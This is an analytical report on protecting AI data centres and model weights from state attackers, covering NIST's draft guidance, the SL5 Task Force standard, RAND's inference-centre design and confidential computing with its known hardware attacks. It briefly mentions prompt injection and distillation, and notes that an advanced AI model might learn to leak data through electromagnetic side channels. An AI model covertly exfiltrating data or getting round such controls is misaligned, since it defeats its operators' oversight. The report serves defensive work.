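NIST has begun similar work on AI data centres with SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft. Besides the hardware and multi-tenant problems described earlier, Guo and Tomlinson list several attacks that come through normal use of a model. In distillation, a customer asks a model a great many questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. Other attackers hide instructions in text that the model will read, or send requests designed to use up as much computation as possible. Door locks and encrypted disks don't help against any of these attacks. Guo and Tomlinson propose recording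 requests and answers at the AI gateway and using software, including other AI models, to look for suspicious patterns.

Other attacks come through software that the operator installs. In December 2022, attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among those used by PyTorch, a popular open-source library for building AI models. A company that trains one model across several sites must also protect the long-distance links between them. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI agents have become insiders because operators give them access to internal systems and let them act without constant supervision.

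Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust to limit the damage from any one intrusion. Under zero trust, the operator assumes that someone has already broken in. Every person, device and program must prove its identity for each request, and receives only the access it needs. In an older style of network, a firewall separates outsiders from insiders, and anyone inside can reach a great deal. With zero trust, if an intruder took over the server that filters training data, for example, the storage system would refuse that server's requests for checkpoints.

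The draft's claim that zero trust prevents model theft even after an attacker compromises one component is too strong, because the outcome depends on which component it is. A server that runs the model is authorised to load the weights, so an intruder who controls it can make requests that pass every check. The operator then has to notice that the server is sending out more data than its work requires, or limit how much it can send. Guo and Tomlinson mention such limits for high-security sites.

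They combine zero trust with a hardware root of trust, a security component whose code nobody can change after manufacture. It checks the firmware before the server starts, and the firmware then checks the operating system. This helps against attackers who alter the start-up software so that their access survives a reinstallation of the operating system.

Their remaining advice concerns mistakes and breakdowns as much as attacks. A person should give final approval to critical actions, such as putting a new model into public service. When a server fails during training, the other servers can sometimes recompute only the lost part of a step, which is quicker than returning to the last checkpoint. Guo and Tomlinson also want operators to design security into a site from the start and continuously check that it complies with the rules. These principles are sensible, but the draft has no list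 of controls that an auditor could test.

### A worked example: the management plane

FAI recommends treating the management plane as a "Tier-0" network, an example of turning a principle into a set of controls. Tier 0 is a common corporate security term for the systems that control all the others. These systems get the strictest protection because anyone who controls them can take over the rest.

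At a company with 20,000 servers and a single management network, an intruder who steals an administrator's password could reach the baseboard management controllers, the small processors that can restart a server and replace its firmware. Research cited by Guo and Tomlinson has found controllers with insecure remote interfaces and flaws that let an attacker move from the controller to the server itself. The intruder could install altered firmware on one machine, then repeat the process on the others.

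The company can begin by isolating the network. The supercomputer overlay calls for a defined route into the management zone, such as a single guarded gateway, separate from users' routes. The company could also block the controllers from contacting one another, because they normally need to talk only to the management software. An intruder who took over one controller would then have no direct path to the other 19,999.

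Guo and colleagues require multifactor authentication for access to a supercomputer, so a stolen password alone would no longer be enough to log in. They note that many centres never make users log in again during a session, but still require it in the management zone. The company could also add control AC-3(2), which requires two authorised people to approve a specified action. None of NIST's three baselines includes this control, so anyone writing an overlay would have to add it. Applying it to every restart would frustrate staff at a site where hardware fails daily, but the company could reserve it for firmware changes and for commands that affect many servers at once.

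The firmware needs its own check. Control SI-7(15) requires an operator to verify a digital signature or similar proof before installing specified software or firmware. The control is in NIST's high baseline but not the moderate one, so FAI's choice of starting baseline determines whether it is included by default. The operator should also refuse old versions that carry a valid signature but have known flaws. A hardware root of trust can then check the firmware again whenever the server starts.

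Security updates are hard to schedule because a training run can last longer than the deadline for fixing a flaw. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and leave operators to make special arrangements. An operator could install the update on a few spare servers, watch them for a day, and update the rest in groups after a checkpoint. A serious flaw might justify stopping the run sooner, and someone needs to be given the authority to do so before an emergency.

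The management network is relatively easy to monitor. Its traffic consists largely of commands and readings of temperature, power and fan speed, so ordinary security tools can examine it. The links between accelerators carry far too much data for these tools.

The result is much safer than the original network, and the company could buy or configure nearly all of it today. Three weaknesses remain. The manufacturer could sign malicious firmware, either knowingly or because someone had broken into its systems. Two administrators could collude to approve it. Or a technician standing at the rack could rewrite the memory chip that holds the firmware. FAI recommends vetting firmware suppliers but notes that few companies make AI hardware, so a dissatisfied buyer has little bargaining power.

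FAI similarly wants operators to treat the systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged and to protect them against theft and tampering. One option is to let the training job save new checkpoints but not change old ones. Before resuming from a checkpoint, the software would verify that nobody had altered it. Copying a checkpoint out of the storage zone would need the same two approvals as a firmware change. FAI also recommends written plans for incidents such as a stolen model or a poisoned checkpoint, because ordinary response plans don't cover them. After discovering tampering, for example, a company may have to decide whether to discard weeks of training.

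### The missing parts

SP 800-239 does not cover the three remaining ways into the management plane, which are through the supply chain, the staff and the building. Guo and Tomlinson recognise that an attack on power or cooling could shut a service down, but they leave that, too, to NIST's separate effort. Critics can reasonably object that NIST has started with the parts that civilian computer security already handles best. States have other options, such as recruiting an employee or tampering with a shipment.

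NIST describes the separate effort as ongoing, but the July draft gives no date for it. As of August 2026, NIST's page for Guo and Tomlinson's work listed no later version. Even the final text will be an analysis on which NIST intends to base later guidelines. NIST published the equivalent analysis for supercomputers, *High-Performance Computing Security*, in February 2024, and the finished overlay 27 months later. At that pace, an AI overlay would not appear before 2029, even if NIST finalised its present analysis immediately. NIST may move faster this time, because the White House asked for the standards in its AI Action Plan.

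The guidance is voluntary for private companies. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects that it could still become part of government contracts, as SP 800-53 did. The firm also notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but directs most of its measures at operators.

Supporters of the civilian approach can reply that SP 800-53 already has groups of controls for buildings, staff and suppliers. An overlay can make these controls stricter, and the SL5 Task Force has begun to do so. But NIST's supercomputer overlay provides little to build on. The 2025 draft adapts only two physical controls, emergency power and protection from water damage, and it relaxes the first by letting centres go without backup power for the computing zone. It adapts no controls on staff or suppliers.

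The baselines also require little in these areas. The catalogue includes a control against electromagnetic eavesdropping, PE-19, but no baseline requires it. FAI found that data-centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection of this kind outside classified settings. Control PS-3 requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access, but lets it decide what the screening involves. A company could comply by running a routine criminal records check, which would be unlikely to identify an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

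## The case for building to the standard of classified facilities

NIST's catalogue lets a company decide how strong to make its walls and how thoroughly to check new employees' backgrounds. Supporters of the classified approach think this leaves too much to the company when the attacker is a foreign intelligence service. They would adapt to AI the rules that governments wrote to protect their own secrets from such attackers.

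### Military-grade rules for the riskiest models

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that AI laboratories are "treated as commercial ventures when they are already operating as strategic sites". He compares them to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories. A drug company mainly has to disclose what it knows and show that its products are safe, but an AI laboratory also has to keep out Chinese and Russian spies. Arnold calls expecting a company to do that alone "a recipe for failure".

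Arnold was answering people who think that companies already have enough reason to be careful and that export controls will hold China back. Arnold also criticised a compromise proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to require developers by law to disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold supports disclosure and has written extensively about the harms of government secrecy, but argues that "transparency can't protect AI labs from Chinese espionage and sabotage" and that secure buildings and supply chains take years to create, while AI models improve in months.

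The strictest rules would apply only to the most dangerous models. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Developers of intermediate models would have to test them for safety and publish information about them, and the state would enforce secrecy for their weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, Arnold wants government-audited data centres, federal clearances for staff, and a new classification system that treats the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. The government would pay part of the cost.

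Much of Arnold's evidence comes from an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a US consultancy. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Gladstone concluded that neither existing data centres nor AI laboratories could stop a capable state from stealing model weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US think tank IAPS, reached a similar conclusion about sites under construction. These findings are good reason to think current security is too weak, but they don't show that the methods of classified facilities are the best remedy.

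Arnold's tiers would also be hard to put into practice. One proposed test of a high-risk model is whether it preserves its goals under adversarial conditions, which nobody can yet measure reliably. The new classification system would probably need new legislation, because the current executive order doesn't cover models that a company trains with its own money and data. The essay also doesn't describe what a secure data centre would look like.

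### Why supporters want to decide years ahead

The SL5 Task Force has gone furthest in describing such a standard. It was founded in March 2025 as a project of a US non-profit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, and about 100 specialists from AI laboratories, government and data-centre companies have since joined its technical work. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the task force's standard in March 2026. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but say these people don't necessarily endorse it.

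The Task Force wants AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding they need it. A company can change its login rules in a week, but adding a continuous shielded wall around a hall full of working servers would be hard, because the company would have to shut down the servers and cut and reroute their pipes and cables. Chips have an even earlier deadline, since their designers must include any security features before the final design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limit the first version to measures that "cannot be retrofitted on short notice".

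Proponents of this standard mainly have in mind a laboratory whose models have almost automated AI research. Such a laboratory might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That makes the proposal more commercially plausible, because keeping a model in a highly secure facility loses no sales if the model serves no outside customers.

Under the plan, a company would pay for the building now but could wait to apply the most disruptive rules until a model became dangerous enough to justify them. If that never happened, some of the money would be wasted. Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much, so a company's board couldn't yet weigh the cost against the risk.

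### Red zones and black zones

The design divides each site into red and black zones, terms taken from SCIFs, the rooms where the US government protects its most sensitive intelligence. Any machine with a network connection to protected models or secrets must be in a red zone. A black zone has no such connection, although it may be in the same building. A company's payroll computers could be in a black zone, but a researcher who works on the protected network from a distant office in San Francisco would need a red zone there too.

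The red zones contain smaller areas called weight enclaves, which hold the machines that work directly with the model weights. The whole network is cut off from the internet, and hardware at each enclave's border limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave must fit within a single facility.

The rules for the red zone's shell come from ICD 705, the US directive on SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that muffles speech, and the openings for air, power and fire-fighting equipment must not create gaps in it. The shell may have windows only where a safety code requires them, and they must stay shut and block radio signals and light. Wireless devices are banned, so everything inside uses cables. Microphones and video-conferencing equipment are also banned, so a researcher has to leave the red zone to join a video call.

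In classified facilities, sensors cover every entrance and detect movement inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved safes, and within five if they are not. A running server can't be kept in a safe, so a data hall would presumably fall under the five-minute rule. A remote site would then need its own response force, since few police departments could guarantee a response that fast.

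Entry is through a chamber with interlocking doors, and two authorised people must be present in the red zone at all times. If an accelerator fails and only the manufacturer's engineer can repair it, an employee with the highest level of the company's own vetting must escort the engineer continuously and log what they do. At a large site, where hardware fails every day, such visits would be routine, so the operator would have to either employ many escorts or train its own staff to do most repairs.

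Thiergart and colleagues apply a similar rule to commands. Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights, or on the encryption keys that protect them, and at least one must be a specially vetted custodian. The company could enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. An employee who had been bribed or threatened would then need an accomplice to copy a model. But each company decides which commands the rule covers, and a company that left out routine checkpoint transfers would fail to cover one of the easiest ways to steal weights.

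### Shielding the racks

Researchers have begun to show that electromagnetic signals leaking from processors can reveal parts of an AI model. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered weights from the specialised AI circuits of a small Nvidia processor. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that an earlier attack recovered weights from the general-purpose circuits of an Nvidia chip with high accuracy. Horvath and colleagues also ran a language model on a consumer graphics card and detected its signals from a metre away, through glass.

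Nobody has publicly demonstrated stealing a frontier model this way. Horvath and colleagues held their probe against the chip to recover the weights of a very small network, and they describe their test at one metre as exploratory. A frontier model may have trillions of weights, and many chips working at once would obscure one another's signals. But if a company has adapted a public model by changing a small set of weights, an attacker needs to steal only those changes. SL5 also assumes an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of published research, so the lack of a public demonstration isn't very reassuring.

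An intruder's software could also make a computer leak data on purpose. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a paper from MIRI, a US non-profit that studies AI risk, cites an experiment that used ordinary memory chips to send 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced AI model might learn to send such signals itself.

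How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. At 100,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about two months to leak. At 5,000 bits per second it would take more than three years, and frontier models are considerably larger. But a 256-bit encryption key would leak in a fraction of a second at either speed, and an attacker who already had an encrypted copy of the model might need only the key to read it.

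The draft therefore requires a shield around each rack in a weight enclave that processes protected models, in addition to the shielding in the walls. The rack shield must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz.

Radio shielding of 100 decibels is more than an ordinary SCIF provides. A SCIF doesn't always need a radio barrier, and where it does, the barrier may be foil between two sheets of plasterboard, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. The foil turns in by 15 to 20 centimetres at the floor and ceiling, and the screws that hold the second sheet puncture it. Reaching 100 decibels takes a metal enclosure on all six sides, with special doors, filters on the power lines, and treated openings for pipes and air. The difference may be smaller at new sites, because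 newer versions of ICD 705 require radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors, according to Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space*.

Thiergart and colleagues take the 100-decibel figure from the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), but the NSA sets that figure for the filters on power lines. It lists the enclosure's required values in a separate chart, and testers measure magnetic fields, electric fields and radio waves separately. Slowly changing magnetic fields are especially hard to block, so aiming for 100 decibels against them at 1 kilohertz could require a much heavier enclosure. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks must meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one.

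A shielded rack also has to let out a lot of heat. Each air duct and cooling pipe is a possible gap in the shield, and MIRI warns that the water in a pipe can itself carry sound or electrical signals. The NSA requires an enclosure to keep its performance for five years without major maintenance. Testers check the door frames, ducts and joints, and the lowest reading becomes the enclosure's rating. On a rack that technicians open often, the door seals would probably be the weak point.

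MIRI estimates that the parts for a simpler system would cost less than one per cent of the price of the computers. The system would enclose eight racks together in sheet metal, with sensors to detect stray signals and jammers to mask them. But MIRI designed it for inspectors checking compliance with an AI treaty, who could tolerate a leak of a few thousand bits per second, which would be too much for an operator protecting encryption keys. The estimate is also based on three weeks of research and excludes the guards and inspections that the system relies on.

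### A classified facility without the government

A private company can copy a SCIF's walls without permission, but it can't appoint a government inspector or issue a clearance. Thiergart and colleagues therefore replace each official element with a private one. Protected models and secrets take the place of classified information. The company's chief security officer or manager of site security, rather than a government accreditor, approves the building. The company's own five-level vetting replaces the security clearance.

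These substitutions change who makes the difficult decisions. A government official must be able to justify classifying a document, but under the draft each company sets the level of capability at which a model needs protection. A company in a hurry could set that level just above the capability of its newest model. The security chief who approves the building works for the people who lose money if the building opens late. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

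The draft is stricter than the government's rules in some respects and weaker in others:

| Subject | US government practice | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cables that leave the secure area | Need a protected route only if the data is unencrypted | Stricter: all traffic from a weight enclave needs hardened conduit and alarmed cables, even if encrypted |
| Electromagnetic shielding | A specialist decides what each site needs | Stricter: every rack that processes protected models in a weight enclave has its own shield |
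| Encryption between sites | Agencies and contractors can use devices that the NSA has certified to its highest standard, Type 1 | Weaker: commercial devices that meet a lower standard, two in a row |
| Approval of the building | A government official accredits it | Weaker: the company approves its own building |
| Trust in staff | The government investigates and clears them | Weaker: the company uses only the information it can lawfully obtain |

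The two encryption devices must come from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one wouldn't expose the data. This makes the encryption rule a smaller concession than it may seem. The NSA follows the same principle when it lets agencies protect classified information with commercial products. Letting a company approve its own buildings and staff is harder to defend because it removes the outside check. The company could employ former government inspectors, but it could still overrule them.

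Private companies also can't get chips through the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which manufactures some sensitive components, unless they are working on a government contract. The draft calls for them to keep lists of approved manufacturers and inspect what they buy.

### What the Task Force has not settled

Several of the open questions affect the building's design. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how to separate the power, cooling and fire-fighting systems that several red zones share. They also expect that AI data centres may need an updated version of ICD 705. This weakens the argument for acting immediately, because a company that builds in 2027 could commit to the wrong design. It could still choose a site with a wide perimeter and leave space for shielding and separate cooling pipes, which would be useful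 however these questions are settled.

Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether even two encryption devices can protect a long-distance line between sites against one of the most capable states. If the devices can't, large transfers will have to travel on encrypted disks, and a company may be unable to train one model across several sites. Poisoned training data is another unsolved problem, because the company itself brings the data into the facility. The draft calls for a separate area where software and people screen incoming data, but Thiergart and colleagues accept that no current method reliably detects a sophisticated attack of this kind.

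*About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still listed the standard as version 0.1 after an update in June. The building rules in the Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* were the same as in March. The Task Force planned to build a prototype with AI laboratories in 2026, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It also wants to measure how productive researchers are on an isolated network. Those results could matter more to the laboratories than construction costs.

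### RAND's single-purpose data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a narrower solution, an SL5 facility that only runs finished models. Because it does no training, it doesn't need large deliveries of training data or a constant supply of new code from researchers, and its designers can leave out everything those would require.

The first principle is partitioning, or dividing the system into parts that each do a limited job and can barely affect one another. An intruder who took over the part that receives questions, for example, still couldn't reach the part that stores the weights. Data diodes, the one-way links that classified networks use, connect the parts. An AI service has to receive questions and return answers, so it needs a route in each direction. A diode stops the incoming route from carrying anything out, but the weights could still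 leave by the outgoing route, so the designers have to control what passes through it.

RAND relies on formal verification for these crossings. Engineers write an exact description of what a component may do, then prove mathematically that its design never does anything else. Unlike ordinary testing, which covers only the cases someone thought to try, a proof covers every case the description allows for. However, it can't correct a mistake in the description or protect against an attacker who alters the finished chip. Proofs are also much easier to produce for small, simple components than for a whole operating system, which is one reason RAND wants minimal, purpose-built equipment, designed as a whole from the basic concept down to the circuits.

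*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) arrives at a very similar design for protecting an AI data centre from a state attacker. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young first asked which losses the owner could not accept, rather than starting with a list of attacks or controls. They then listed the steps in the data centre's work, removed every unnecessary step and feature, and wrote rules for the rest. The resulting site has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment and very few people, and it tolerates delays and interruptions.

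They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose computers has "limited upside". This is a serious objection to the SL5 draft, which adapts NIST's general catalogue, and to the civilian overlays. An ordinary server contains much software that a particular AI service never uses, and an attacker needs a flaw in only one piece of it. The Task Force partly addresses the objection by allowing only tested and signed code in the weight enclaves. But it wants to support laboratories that are still inventing new models, and those laboratories can't work with software that never changes.

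RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A disaster agency might load a finished model and use it unchanged for a year. A company that releases a new model every few months and serves millions of customers over the internet could not run its main business this way.

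Given these limits, RAND believes that engineers can build such a facility today with proven technology. In 2024, it thought SL5 was out of reach. Much of the change probably comes from the smaller task, since the design no longer has to protect everything an AI laboratory does. The claim is untested at full scale, and RAND's next step is detailed design and a prototype.

Neither design does much to keep the service running. Arnold cites Gladstone's warning that an attack costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre, and shielded racks would not help if the attacker damaged the power supply outside. The Task Force includes availability among its aims, but most of its building rules are meant to stop secrets from getting out. Comer and Young accept interruptions as part of their design. An emergency service that relied on such a facility would need a second one elsewhere, with its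 own power and another copy of the weights, which would also need protection.

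## The case for protecting the workload inside the chip

Guards, shielded racks and vetted staff keep people away from machines that hold readable secrets. Supporters of confidential computing would instead have the processor keep model weights and customers' data encrypted everywhere outside the chip. An administrator or technician who reached the server would then have nothing useful to copy, and the company could rely less on its building and staff for security.

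Protecting the workload inside the chip is most attractive in shared data centres, where the tenant, the model owner and the operator each distrust the other two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design meant to hide the weights from everyone but the model owner, and the questions and answers from everyone but the tenant. This would let the operator assure the model owner and the tenant that it does not see their data.

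Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are not yet practical for large models, so some part of the machine has to hold readable copies of the model's weights and the questions sent to it. A trusted execution environment is meant to be a part that none of the three companies can look into.

### From the factory key to the encrypted answer

Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host server never have access to this key. A valid signature therefore shows that a message came from a genuine chip.

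When the GPU starts, a fixed component inside it loads the firmware only if Nvidia has signed it. The system also measures the software it loads, which means it calculates a short fingerprint of each piece. Changing a single character of the software would change the fingerprint.

The next step is attestation, in which the hardware signs a report that identifies the chip and lists the fingerprints. A verifier then compares these fingerprints with those of approved versions. If an operator had added a program that copied weights, the fingerprints wouldn't match. Nvidia's verification service checks reports from both the GPU and the server's main processor (CPU), because they share the work.

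The weights arrive encrypted, and the model owner's key service releases the decryption key only after the attestation report passes the check. To protect that key in transit, the program in the trusted execution environment creates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in the report. The service encrypts the decryption key with this public key, so only that program can decrypt it.

From then on, the CPU encrypts the program's memory, and the CPU and GPU encrypt everything they send each other. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that each message has a tag that reveals any alteration. Both ends also count the messages, so an attacker can't record a valid one and resend it later.

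The GPU has to decrypt data to calculate with it, so Nvidia blocks other ways of reading the data on the GPU. Confidential mode turns off the debugging port and performance counters, and lets the baseboard management controller read only basic information about the card's health. An intruder in the management plane could still switch the server off, but shouldn't be able to read a tenant's data.

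The GPU encrypts its results before sending them out. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU and destroys the temporary keys, so the next tenant should find nothing left from it.

### One request from a hospital

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the AI developer encrypts its weights and stores them with the operator, which can copy the file but not read it. The operator then starts a program in a trusted execution environment that only loads and runs a model. The program fetches the encrypted weights, sends its attestation report to the developer's key service, receives the key and decrypts the weights.

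The hospital's computer requests an attestation report too. If the report is satisfactory, the computer encrypts the notes with the public key in the report. The operator's ordinary servers pass the encrypted notes to the program, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the GPU. The GPU runs the model and returns an encrypted summary. The program then sends the summary to the hospital, encrypted so that only the hospital can read it. The operator learns when the request arrived and roughly how long it was.

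Some services use a simpler arrangement in which the operator decrypts the notes when they arrive. This arrangement protects the developer's weights but not the patient's privacy, so a hospital buying a "confidential" service needs to ask where the notes are decrypted.

Everyone must now trust the program, because it can read both the weights and the notes. A developer that compiled the program alone could add code that leaked the notes, and an operator that did so could add code that leaked the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest letting all three parties inspect the source code. Each can then compile it and check that the result is identical to the running program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct. The developer must also withdraw approval from old versions with known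 flaws, or an attacker could start one and still receive the key.

The key service is another weak point. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rule on who may decrypt the weights, and the cloud company could bypass that rule. At SL4 and SL5, RAND therefore calls for a key that the trusted execution environment creates and never releases. Such a key is harder to manage, partly because some of these environments have no permanent storage.

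The design protects only finished models. Training a model outside a trusted execution environment creates readable weights before the protection begins, so the company must either destroy every readable copy or train the model in a protected environment as well.

### What current accelerators support

Nvidia introduced the protection with its Hopper GPUs. Blackwell added encryption of the links between GPUs, and Vera Rubin extended the protection to a larger group of chips:

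| Generation | Largest protected group | Links between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Eight GPUs in one server | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell | Eight GPUs in one server | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin | A rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

Nvidia left the links between Hopper GPUs unencrypted to improve performance. It announced the Vera Rubin rack at the start of 2026, and VentureBeat described it as the first system to protect a whole rack with confidential computing. The rack is now in production, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, which lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Lambda among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

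Encryption takes time, and operators would be reluctant to use it if it wasted much of an expensive chip's capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides the most detailed recent measurements, from running the same jobs on one server with the protection on and off.

| Work | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, adapted software | Under 1% |
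| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13%, or 24% with a faster 8-bit number format |

The calculations themselves are barely slower. Much of the slowdown comes from the CPU's commands to the GPU, which each take about 12 microseconds longer with encryption. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of producing text. The delays added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, and cut output by a third. In a synthetic test that bundled all the commands for a step together, the step took only 4% longer.

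Training slows down more than inference because better software can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs. If the cost of a $200 million training run rises in proportion to its length, a 12% slowdown adds about $24 million. A developer might accept that expense to protect the resulting weights, but it is much larger than one would expect from the inference figures.

In Nvidia's own tests on a newer Blackwell server, running confidentially reduced inference performance by 1.0% to 7.5%. Both studies show that a well-configured service can run confidentially with only a modest slowdown, but neither covers a large training cluster. Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between servers, where the protection blocks the fast direct route between GPU memories and data has to pass through both servers' CPUs. The slowdown for frontier training, which uses thousands of servers,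 is therefore still unknown.

A newer connection standard would let the CPU, GPU and network card exchange encrypted data directly. Blackwell GPUs support it, but the CPU must support it too. Intel is adding trusted connections of this kind, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Operators will also have to work with fewer diagnostic tools, because the performance counters that help engineers find faults could also reveal a tenant's data.

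### When someone can touch the server

Trusted execution environments usually rely on the awkward assumption that customers distrust the cloud company as the operator of the software but trust it as the physical host of the machine (*AMD SEV-SNP*). The technology is supposed to work even if the company's administrators are hostile, as long as nobody at the company tampers with the hardware.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access to the server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment. It takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attack exposed protected data, and on Intel machines the researchers also obtained keys for signing attestation reports. With those keys, they could run GPU work without protection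 and still pass Nvidia's attestation check.

The manufacturers did not dispute the results. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that physical attacks were outside the scope of its protection and that it planned no remedy. Intel also kept such attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence at the time that anyone had used the method in a real attack.

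In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another attack, which uses a small, cheap device that someone can install in minutes. The attacker must also control the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). This time, the attack broke freshness, the guarantee that a processor is reading current data rather than an old copy. The researchers could also forge attestation reports on Intel's technology. They coordinated the disclosure with Intel and AMD.

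The equipment for the TEE.fail attack costs less than the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest attacker, though that attacker would lack the skill and physical access to carry it out. A repair technician has the access, and in a colocation data centre may work for either the landlord or the owner of the chips.

Operators can't solve the problem with an ordinary software update. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a similar attack from 2025 to the way CPUs encrypt memory, and concludes that a real fix needs new hardware. It notes that, in the meantime, machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral company host the machine, so that no one with a motive to cheat has physical access to it. This is sensible advice, but it relies on the building and its staff, which confidential computing was supposed to make less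 important.

A remote customer also can't tell from an ordinary attestation report whether the building is guarded. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signed statement from the cloud provider that the machine is in one of its data centres, a form of location check. The paper argues that concern for its reputation deters a provider from attacking its own machines. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but a technician bribed by a foreign intelligence service has no such reputation to lose.

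### Attacks that need no physical access

Other researchers have defeated AMD's protection with software alone, a kind of attack it is explicitly meant to resist. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported the recovery of a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. Attestation depends on that secret, so anyone who has it could forge evidence that a machine is up to date. In September, *Mior* described how someone who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, could read and alter protected memory and forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* reported that AMD's protected virtual machines leak data to privileged software.

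AMD had declined to address TEE.fail, but it assigned SKYFALL an official vulnerability number. This matters to operators because a manufacturer that accepts responsibility for a flaw is likely to fix it. But a company that relied only on the chip would have been exposed until the fix arrived.

Attestation checks which software a machine is running but not whether the customer has reached the intended machine, so an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised one. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The affected systems included one that Meta uses for private AI features in WhatsApp.

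### The chip that the SL5 draft asks for

Thiergart and colleagues, writing for the SL5 Task Force, have two main objections to commercial designs. The first is that Blackwell relies on the CPU's trusted execution environment to isolate its memory and verify code, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can expose an Nvidia GPU. The second is that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

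The second complaint is slightly too broad. Nertney and Mandakolathur include "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia means to stop, and exclude only sophisticated ones. Their examples of basic attacks include devices that tap the connection to the CPU's memory. But Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to protect that memory, and both exclude such attacks from the threats they defend against. TEE.fail, which appeared two months after Nvidia last revised the document, showed that Nvidia's promise to stop basic physical attacks was too strong.

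Thiergart and colleagues want an accelerator that can protect a model even when its host server is hostile. Nvidia already provides some of what they ask for:

| Feature in the SL5 draft | Nvidia's current chips |
|---|---|
| Identity key fixed in the chip at manufacture | Provided |
| Firmware that runs only with the manufacturer's signature | Provided |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Provided within a Blackwell server or a Vera Rubin rack |
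| Memory that the host cannot read, under the accelerator's own control | Blackwell depends on the CPU |
| Signature checks on every program the accelerator runs | Blackwell depends on the CPU |
| Protection against harmful combinations of approved operations | Missing |
| Tamper protection for the processor cores and memory | Nvidia excludes sophisticated attacks |

Under the draft, the accelerator would cut off the host's access to the accelerator's memory before decrypting anything, and would encrypt the results before restoring access. If it detected tampering, it could erase its secrets. Ascend-CC, a research design published in 2024, already doesn't require the owner to trust the CPU.

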